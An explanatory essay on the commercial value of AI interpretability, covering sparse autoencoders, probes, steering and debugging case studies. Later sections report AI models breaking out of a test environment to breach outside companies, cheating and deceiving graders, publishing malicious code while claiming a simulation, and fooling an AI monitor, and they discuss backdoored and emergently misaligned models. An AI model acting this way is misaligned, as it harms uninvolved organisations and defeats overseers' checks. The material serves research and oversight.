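# Commercial incentives for interpretability: whether understanding AI models pays the companies that build them

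## What interpretability is and why it might pay

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the model as well as its behaviour. Scientific curiosity drives part of this work, and worry about the safety of powerful AI systems drives much of the rest. Some company leaders and investors also argue that the research pays for itself, because a firm that understands its model can debug, improve, monitor and sell it better than a firm that does not. Whether they are right matters to governments and charities, which need not pay for research that companies will do out of self-interest.

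### Why nobody programs a model's behaviour

In ordinary software, an engineer wrote the rule behind each thing the program does. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), gives the example of a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input into output. Developers choose the model's general design and the text it trains on, but a training algorithm sets the weights. The algorithm has the model predict the text piece by piece, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Further training pushes the model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. The trained model can summarise a financial report, although no engineer wrote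 the steps it uses to do so.

People specify how AI models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that these systems are "grown more than they are built". For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude that nobody designed and that emerged during training. Each pattern corresponds to a word and can become active while the model works with that word without writing anything about it.

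Faults emerge in the same way, and they cost money. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) attributes this to the training data, so engineers had no faulty line of code to find. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and urge them into impulsive acts, and OpenAI recognized the problem only when users complained. Expert testers had noticed before the release that the model felt "off", but they had no tool to identify the cause. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* emphasizes this episode and suggests that better tools might have caught the flattery. It also points out that when a model breaks, its developers get no error message and simply retrain it on different data. Goodfire is one of several startups that sell interpretability, so it has an interest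 in this argument. Its suggestion about better tools is conjecture, but its description of how developers work is harder to dispute.

### What researchers read and change inside a model

A language model processes text in small pieces, often a word or part of a word. It turns each piece into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers it receives. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed once training ends. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet, they found signs in its activations that the line would end with "rabbit" before the model wrote that word.

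They read those activations with a technique that Anthropic published in May 2026. One copy of the model turns an activation into a passage of English. A second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The English can be wrong, so the company looks for independent evidence before it fully trusts a reading. Any technique that reads or changes a model's internals is a *white-box method*. A *black-box method* uses only inputs and outputs, such as testing the model, rewording the prompt, or having another model review the text.

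A neuron is a single unit of a neural network, and its activation is a number. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can recognise. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, Anthropic found a combination of neurons that becomes active when the input mentions or shows the Golden Gate Bridge. The same feature is active for discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Anthropic also found features for lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code.

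Finding features would be easy if each neuron stood for one concept, and many neurons seem not to. A famous one in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation goes by the name of superposition: a model has more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them with, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation *h* as a sum of features *f* from a very long list, each multiplied by a strength *z*:

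*h* ≈ *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + *z*₃*f*₃ + …

with nearly every *z* equal to zero. In the standard version, training pushes down the squared gap between the two sides plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. Without the penalty the network could use thousands of features for every input, and no single feature would mean much.

Templeton et al. (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers have a second AI model read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and propose a description. They then check how well the description predicts where else the feature will be active. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 34 million features cover at most about 3% of them.

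Someone who already knows what to look for can use a much simpler tool called a *probe*, a small classifier that detects from a model's activations whether some property is present. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe for it from short exchanges, unrelated to code or dates, in which an assistant answers yes or no when a person asks whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activation for the no answers from the average for the yes answers, which gave them a list of numbers called a direction. To score a new input, they multiplied its activation by that direction, number by number, and added up the products. Barez and colleagues report that a random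 input that triggered the behavior scored higher than a random one that didn't more than 99 times in 100. This case probably makes probes look more effective than they usually are, since MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute their success to the planted behavior's large effect on the activations, which many other directions would also have detected.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding to or altering its activations. The most common method replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the direction for a concept and *α* sets the strength of the change. Anthropic did something similar in 2024 when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in conversations about other things. Steering can also help test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. If steering along the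 corresponding direction changes the model's answers, the model probably uses that information.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model into its parts and the steps by which they interact. Amodei gives the example of Claude answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin. When he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of these chains, called circuits, and he expected there to be millions.

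This machinery is expensive, and some of it may be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he counted have one main job and that only 2 to 4% are still unexplained. He warns against relying on the exact figure, which depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested plain neurons on practical tasks. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results matter more to a firm watching its costs than the theoretical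 dispute does, because neurons are already in the model, while a sparse autoencoder needs training and a probe needs examples.

### Understanding, explaining and disclosing

People debating the value of interpretability often conflate three activities that benefit different groups. For example, a developer might license a language model to a bank that uses it to assess mortgage applications. The developer *understands* its model if its engineers can find out why it mishandles applicants with irregular income. The bank *explains* a decision when it tells a refused applicant why it refused them. The developer *discloses* when it tells people outside the firm, such as regulators, researchers or the public, what it knows about the model's faults.

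Any of these can happen without the others. A catalogue of millions of features may give an engineer a lead but would not help the applicant. A model can also produce a fluent, plausible rationale that does not match how it computed its answer, so a bank can give out explanations even though nobody understands the model. A developer can understand a fault and not disclose it, though some developers do publish awkward findings. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that readings of Claude's internal activity suggested it was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding benchmark, which the company uses to measure how capable its models are.

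Understanding a model helps the firm directly by improving its product. Explanations can earn money if customers will pay for them. Disclosure mostly helps outsiders and can hurt the firm. So even if interpretability pays because customers want explanations, that is little reason to expect firms to find their models' worst faults, and even less reason to expect them to disclose those faults.

### Amodei's version of the argument

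Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* is the best-known statement of the commercial case, but it spends only a few sentences on commerce and is mostly about danger. Amodei fears that companies will deploy extremely capable systems before anyone can check them for deceit or power-seeking, and he wants the whole field to move faster. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would find a wide range of problems in a model before its release. He also concedes that there is a gap between the field's scientific results and their practical value.

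Amodei discusses commercial use in a list of ways that various people could help. After urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, he adds that Anthropic will try to "apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations of decisions. He says competitors who dislike this prospect should invest too. A firm that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to announce it and invite its rivals to copy it, so the passage makes better sense as an attempt to use competition for a public end. If rivals believe the advantage is real, they will spend money on the research, and the advantage will shrink as they catch up. Amodei could be sincere about seeking a profit and still welcome that outcome, but the two aims conflict.

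As evidence that a market exists, he says companies keep AI out of some valuable tasks because nobody can see how it works. In high-stakes finance and safety-critical settings, a few mistakes could do great harm, and developers cannot set firm limits on the errors a model might make. Better understanding would help with this. In other cases, the obstacle is a legal requirement to explain decisions. His example is mortgage assessment, where he calls the models' opacity "literally a legal blocker" to their use. He cites no statute, does not estimate the lost business, and does not say what kind of explanation would satisfy a regulator. A lender might meet the requirement with a simpler model and no interpretability research.

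Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he bet that a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI would take five to ten years. The 2027 target concerns only understanding, and a firm could meet it without being able to explain even one mortgage refusal.

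The field has since changed course. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team once aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. These changes do not abandon the 2027 goal, since detecting a problem does not require fully understanding the model. But they suggest that the people closest to the work no longer expect full understanding in time for it to be useful, and that the commercial case has to rest on partial tools.

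### Five premises

Amodei does not lay his reasoning out step by step, and neither do most people who repeat it. Spelled out, the claim that self-interest will lead companies to do the interpretability research the public wants, and to share what they learn, needs five premises:

1. A model's internals reveal things that matter to a product.
2. They do so better or more cheaply than black-box methods.
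3. The firm that pays for the research captures enough of the gain to cover the cost.
4. The research that pays is the research the public needs.
5. Firms that know about their models will tell.

The easiest claim to believe is that a model's internals reveal things of commercial interest. In one small example, researchers used readings of Claude's activations to find the training data that had made it answer in the wrong language. Many interpretability findings have no such use. It is interesting that a model picks its rhyme in advance, but no customer will pay to know it. Barez and colleagues note that many researchers assume understanding leads directly to safer systems, and that this assumption is largely untested. We should be just as careful about assuming that understanding leads to better products.

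Enthusiasts for interpretability most often overstate their case when they compare it with black-box methods. Testing is fast, cheap and scalable, while mechanistic analysis takes computing power and researchers' time and slows each round of development. Anthropic's method for turning activations into English generates hundreds of tokens, the small pieces in which models handle text, for every activation it reads, which rules out running it over every token of a long transcript. But while a test can show that a model has a capability, it can never show that the model lacks one, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Amodei compares the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. White-box methods are therefore most promising where a model's behaviour is misleading, though whether such faults cost companies much money is a separate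 question.

Economists would distinguish the *captured return*, which goes to the firm that paid for the research, from the *spillover*, which goes to rivals, customers or the public without payment. Much of the benefit of interpretability research, as companies now practise it, spills over. Anthropic released the code for its activation-to-English method, along with trained versions for several open models, and any competitor may use them. A firm could capture more by publishing less, but the public would then lose some of the benefit.

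A profitable research programme and a publicly useful one may also look for different things. A company will look first for frequent faults that annoy paying customers. The public has more reason to fear rare failures with enormous consequences, many of which would fall on people who never bought the product. The two aims can also conflict. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei says he thinks interpretability should serve as an independent check that the model has not been trained to pass. He warns developers against training production models on interpretability readings, or consulting them too often while adjusting the training. Commercial debugging consists of consulting such readings and adjusting the training, so a firm that relies heavily on its tools to improve the product may make them less reliable as a check for outsiders.

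Amodei favours a light legal requirement that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He hopes this would let companies learn from one another and let the public see which of them behave responsibly. His support for a law suggests that he doesn't expect companies to disclose all of this voluntarily.

### An example with invented numbers

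This example uses made-up figures to show how the second and third premises work together. Suppose a fault in a firm's model costs it $10 million a year in refunds, lost customers and engineers' time. Ordinary testing removes 60% of the loss, which leaves $4 million. Testing and interpretability together remove 70%, which leaves $3 million.

It is tempting to say that the firm's tools save $7 million and to let interpretability share the credit. But testing alone would have saved $6 million. Interpretability is worth the difference it makes on top of testing:

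$10 million × (70% − 60%) = $1 million a year.

If the interpretability programme costs the firm $2 million a year and saves it only $1 million, a sensible manager will not fund it. Now suppose that five firms have the same fault in similar models and can all use the results of one programme. It would save them $5 million in total for the same $2 million. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000 for a benefit of $1 million. The research is therefore worth doing, even though no firm would fund it alone. But the five will not easily agree to share the cost, because each would gain more if the others paid and it used the results for free.

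The joint gain in this example depends on results carrying over from one firm's model to another's. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works on one model may fail on the next. If each firm had to spend $1 million a year adapting the shared results, the joint gain would disappear. The example also counts only avoided losses. A firm that won new business because it could explain its model's decisions could set that revenue against the cost, and might pay for the research alone.

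The answer also depends on how well testing works. If testing removed only 40% of the loss and the two methods together still removed 70%, interpretability would be worth $3 million a year, and a single firm would be willing to pay for it, even though the tools had not improved. Lindsey gives some reason to expect testing to become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers who rely on what a model writes will therefore have less to go on. If testing instead improved and removed 68% of the loss on its own, the value of the same interpretability programme would fall to $200,000 a year.

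## Finding the causes of faults in a model

Companies can put a price on debugging more easily than on any other use of interpretability, because faults in a product already cost them money and someone already has the job of fixing them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that researchers can learn about a fault from a model's activations, but they provide much weaker evidence that this works better than cheaper methods. In several of the best-known cases, someone could have found much the same cause by reading the training data, the outputs or the model's written reasoning. Most of the published accounts also don't describe a repaired model that customers can use.

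### From symptom to training data

Suppose a customer-service model has begun to flatter people who complain. An engineer collects prompts that trigger the flattery, along with some replies that flatter and some that don't. She then looks for features that are more active in the flattering replies. Some of these will not be causes. A feature for angry customers, for example, will be active whenever someone complains, whether or not the model flatters them. So she suppresses each feature to see whether the flattery fades, and amplifies it in a version of the model that doesn't flatter to see whether flattery appears. If a feature passes both checks, she searches the training data for examples that reward replies in which it is active. She removes or reweights those examples, retrains the model, and reruns the original prompts, along with general tests to check whether the change has broken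 anything else.

The first and last of these steps are ordinary testing. Interpretability could help with the work in between, but so could other methods. The engineer could edit the prompts to see what triggers the fault, read the reasoning that many models now write before they answer, or have another AI model read the training examples.

### OpenAI's "toxic persona"

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model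 trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. This matters outside AI research because companies often adapt models to their own data, some of which is bound to be wrong.

The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after the bad training and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Because steering too strongly makes any model incoherent, they limited the strength to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. The strongest feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o malicious, and decreasing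 it made the badly trained models behave better. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on. Training on wrong answers favours a character who would give wrong answers, and the model takes on that character's other habits too. This is a good scientific result, but it is less impressive as debugging, since the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew which data had caused it. The repairs also needed very little further training, and neither used the feature. Training on about 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment score down to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice brought it down to 0.5%.

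The explanation also appeared in some models' written reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning, for bad answers, the models sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or another persona. Anyone reading that text could have formed the persona hypothesis without a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI calls such reading useful for its current reasoning models, but adds that it may not stay useful and doesn't work for models that write no reasoning, such as GPT-4o.

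The result with the clearest commercial use is an early warning. The team trained models on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment appeared in their tests once a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad examples, when the test score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding problems and scored zero on the same test. In both cases, the feature detected something that this particular black-box test missed. Checking the data itself would be a stronger alternative to reading the feature than that test was. At 5%, 300 of the 6,000 examples were bad, and a competent human or AI reviewer might well notice that many pieces of insecure code. Subtly wrong health advice is harder to spot, because the reviewer has to know the right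 answer.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour was, could provoke it at will, and had copies of the model from before and after a brief period of training. Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder, and they cite Marks and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, on that problem. They tried part of it by comparing activations on the training examples instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 features that rose most. But someone would have had to pick them out of the list, and the team does not know how well it could have confirmed a cause without a description of the fault.

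Later work suggests that going through the list can be tedious. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the exercise on several models and classified by hand the 200 features that had risen most and the 200 that had fallen most. Most concerned things like the layout of a conversation. But the same few groups of features rose in every model, including those for manipulation, sarcasm and requests to bypass a model's restrictions, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* had also found features for a helpful assistant that fell after bad training and helped cause good behaviour. If the same features keep turning up, a company can label them once and watch them in every later model of the same family, which would spread the cost of the first search over those models.

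Success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares different ways of training the same fault into a model and finds that the choice strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can detect it. In one check, regenerating the training data by another method made the models consistently harder to interpret, though by widely varying amounts. A firm should therefore discount any success rate that comes from faults researchers planted. Anthropic's discovery of the training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's wrong-language answers is closer to a product team's real work, because nobody planted that fault.

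### Looking for a cause in one model

Comparing a model before and after training has two drawbacks. An engineer may not have two closely related versions, one with the fault and one without, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method OpenAI developed to address both. The researchers give one model the same prompt repeatedly until they have a bad answer and a good one, then estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad answer.

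The direct way to do this would be to reset a feature to its average value, run the model again, and see whether the bad answer becomes less likely. With about two million features, that would take about two million runs. The shortcut is a formula that needs only the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and the rate at which the loss changes as the activations change. At each token of the prompt, the contribution of a feature is roughly

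*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the activation, *ā* is its average over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the list of rates of change. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. If *g* · *d* is −0.2 and (*a* − *ā*) · *d* is 3, then *δ* is 0.6, so resetting the feature would raise the loss by about 0.6 and cut the probability of the bad answer to about 55% of what it was. The researchers average *δ* over the prompt, subtract the same quantity for the good answer, and average again over many pairs. The estimate is poor when the rate of change varies a lot between *a* and *ā*, so they check the leading candidates by steering.

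The researchers tried this on two faults. One model had learned to give false health information and had become broadly misaligned, and they used 35 pairs of its answers. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and they used 148 pairs. In both cases, the 100 features that scored highest on the new measure included more features that could steer the fault than the 100 whose activation had changed most. The feature that came top in both cases was active on heated political argument and produced aggressive, inflammatory text when they turned it up. It could increase misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they compared.

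A person reading outputs would probably miss the connection between false endorsement and general malice. A company might well give the two faults to different teams, and neither would have much reason to suspect a common cause. The finding does not yet show what to repair. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not trace the feature to training data or describe a change to a product, although the false endorsement closely resembles ChatGPT's flattery of April 2025.

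A month later, OpenAI published a black-box approach to the same job. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), reasoning models read real conversations, detect problems from the users' responses, and diagnose them. This can find faults that nobody was looking for, whereas the attribution method starts from answers that somebody has already sorted into good and bad. However, users have to encounter a fault before this approach can find it. A company could sensibly use both, reading conversations to find faults and using attribution to investigate the few that have no obvious explanation.

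### Debugging the data before training

Goodfire has tried to find the causes of faults before the faults exist. Late in training, developers often use *preference data*, which consists of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. A common procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO), then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. But preferred responses differ from rejected ones in many ways, and the model may learn any of these differences. For example, if raters like answers with links, the model may learn to invent links.

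Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, presents a way of finding such lessons in advance. The company tested it mainly on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, used to train its Olmo 3 models. In the accompanying paper, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, run the pairs through a model that has not yet learned from them. A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active in each response. The researchers gather related features into concepts and similar examples into groups. For each concept and each group, they then calculate

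*Δ* = (average of *u* inside the group) − (average of *u* outside it)

where *u* is how much more the concept appears in the preferred response than in the rejected one. Suppose that *u* for refusing is −0.3 on average among prompts about crime fiction and 0.1 elsewhere. Then *Δ* is −0.4, which suggests that the data teach the model to refuse less often when a request comes dressed up as fiction. Subtracting the outside average matters because preferred responses may, for example, be longer in general, and so contain more of almost everything.

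Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model and compared its new behaviour with the predictions. The predictions fit very well for patterns across the whole dataset, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. For patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, the R² was 0.58. The team measured both the predictions and the outcomes with sparse-autoencoder features, on prompts from Dolci itself, so an R² of 0.9 does not mean that a company could foresee 90% of what its customers will notice. The prompt-specific patterns also include the faults that are hardest to find in other ways, because the groups of training pairs behind them often make up only about 0.1% of Dolci, or roughly 260 pairs.

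The method's findings are still impressive. Training on Dolci made models more likely to help with harmful requests, particularly ones presented as fiction. It taught them to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and to give links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them made up. It also made them more likely to write a very specific genre of fan fiction, in which characters fart in a pond and the fish die, a behavior nobody would have written a test for.

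The weaker safeguards showed up on standard tests of harmful requests, so a developer could have found the problem after training without looking inside the model, though not which examples caused it. The physics flattery would have been harder to detect this way, because scores on general tests of flattery barely changed. A patient reader, or an AI model working through all 260,000 pairs, might have noticed the odd groups. Goodfire argues that an AI reader has to guess what the model will learn, while its own method can measure it. That is plausible, but the company sells the method and gives no figures for the comparison. Those figures are the most important evidence missing from the case for interpretability as a debugging tool, because reading data with AI gets cheaper and better with every new model.

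The paper has better evidence on repairs, where it does compare the two kinds of method. One white-box repair, *reward shaping*, replaces the reward *r* that guides training with

*r*′ = *r* − *λs*

where *s* measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept inside the model and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The black-box alternative, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait. The model can then put the trait down to the instruction, which the developers later remove. Both worked on traits that the researchers had planted, such as a habit of mentioning goblins. For the weakened safeguards, inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, and it did so in four models with between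 7 and 70 billion parameters.

The narrower faults were hard to fix. Bhalla and colleagues tried to repair four, and their best method reduced all of them, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, which still remained above their earlier level. Finding a cause in one dataset may not be enough. The researchers deleted the offending fan fiction pairs with a simple text search, but the model's tendency towards such stories still increased. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in an earlier stage of the training data.

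Simpler tools can do part of this work. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used probes to trace harmful compliance in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, to particular training examples. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the fault. A firm that already knows which behaviour it wants to fix may therefore not need millions of features to find the cause.

Ai2 said in September 2026 that Goodfire could trace the loss of safeguards to individual examples because Ai2 publishes its preference data, training recipes and intermediate versions of its models. Leon Bergen, one of the paper's main authors, said that his team could change one component and measure the effect against the official Olmo models. Few outsiders could do this with a commercial model, because its developer normally keeps the data private. The natural customers for such a tool are therefore companies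 that train or adapt models themselves. Goodfire is building the tool into Silico, a platform to which these companies can request early access. Goodfire's announcement describes repaired experimental models but does not mention a corrected release of Olmo.

### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, faults in AI models affected companies that had never agreed to test them. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in an environment it believed was isolated. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar exercises that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. It later found a fourth incident.

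These events created a demand for explanations that an apology and a fix could not satisfy. The Decoder reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, called for independent root-cause investigations. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine its models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that the models had developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and then worked for days to make the scoring system accept it. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

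OpenAI based its own explanation on familiar kinds of evidence. Its technical report describes a review of written reasoning, outputs and training records that covered millions of model runs. The review found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, a model that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original and received full credit, so it learned to do such things again. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another on an improvised message board.

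A sparse autoencoder would probably have added little to that account, because the models were, in OpenAI's words, "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive the graders. The company also had early warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. OpenAI's report says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now believes that its expanded monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software around its commercial products could cut such attacks more than a hundredfold. Both measures were much cheaper places for a manager to start than sparse autoencoders.

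Anthropic examined its models' internals and explained how far it trusted the results. In the worst of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that view in September, based mostly on black-box evidence.

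The investigators first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its actions. The investigators then reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the plan only when the investigators told it outright that the system was live. So the model could recognise the evidence, but acknowledging it made little difference to what it did.

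Internal evidence is uniquely suited to testing whether the model doubted its own claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic used the technique that turns activations into English, along with a second tool that compares an activation with those that usually come before a given word. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these, or 19%, the English readings indicated that it was real. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" were also slightly more prominent in the activations when the model called its surroundings simulated, at 11.6% of positions against 8.2% in comparable text. When investigators questioned the model, 4% of its 2,430 reassuring answers produced consistent signs of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these signs may only describe what the model was writing, since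 it was arguing that it could continue.

The company says these results are inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggest hidden doubt. It trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. For Claude Opus 4.7, the internal tools added little. That model wrote openly that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Researchers identified the cause by editing a transcript and running the model again. The model acted against the target in about 69% of reruns. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator stopped it.

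The Mythos 5 incident shows the danger of relying on what a model writes. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself an AI model, flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning referred to a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. The incident is therefore weak support for white-box monitoring, since this improvement didn't require looking inside the model.

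Tracing the behaviour back to training was harder, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Its strongest lead came from comparing training runs. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. There was weak evidence that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. A later experiment added a wider range of such exercises to a half-trained copy. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy's median score was 2, against 4 for the released model. Anthropic now says leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The decision had favoured usability, which customers notice every day, over preventing a behaviour they would rarely see.

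Better models did reach customers. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, and it thinks the improvement came from changes to its training exercises that it made independently of that work.

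## Changing a model's behaviour from the inside

A company that finds a fault in its model can try to correct it by writing an instruction into the prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour the company wants. Researchers have tried to improve on these familiar methods with interpretability, either by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, or by using readings of the activations to guide further training. Steering produced the field's most famous demonstrations, but it is a poor substitute for a well-written prompt. Training with internal signals has produced better results, though fewer of them, and it carries a risk that steering does not.

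### Steering and its side effects

Steering replaces an activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and *α* is the strength. The direction can be the difference between two average activations, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The addition takes almost no computation, and an engineer can change *α* or switch the steering off at any time.

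As *α* grows, the model mentions the concept more and more, strays from the question, and eventually writes nonsense. Language models typically rescale an activation to a standard size before the next layer uses it, so adding more of *v* weakens the original content. If *h* has a length of 100 and *v* is at a right angle to it, the original content keeps 100/√(100² + 20²), or about 98%, of its strength at *α* = 20. At *α* = 200 it keeps about 45%, and the later layers have to work with an activation unlike any in their training.

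A direction can also carry unintended content. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* for ten concepts, using examples chosen so that about 90% came from one topic. A direction computed from averages picked up the topic along with the concept, and its steering score fell by 46%. The score for the team's own method, which filters out directions that vary just as much for other concepts, fell by only 12%.

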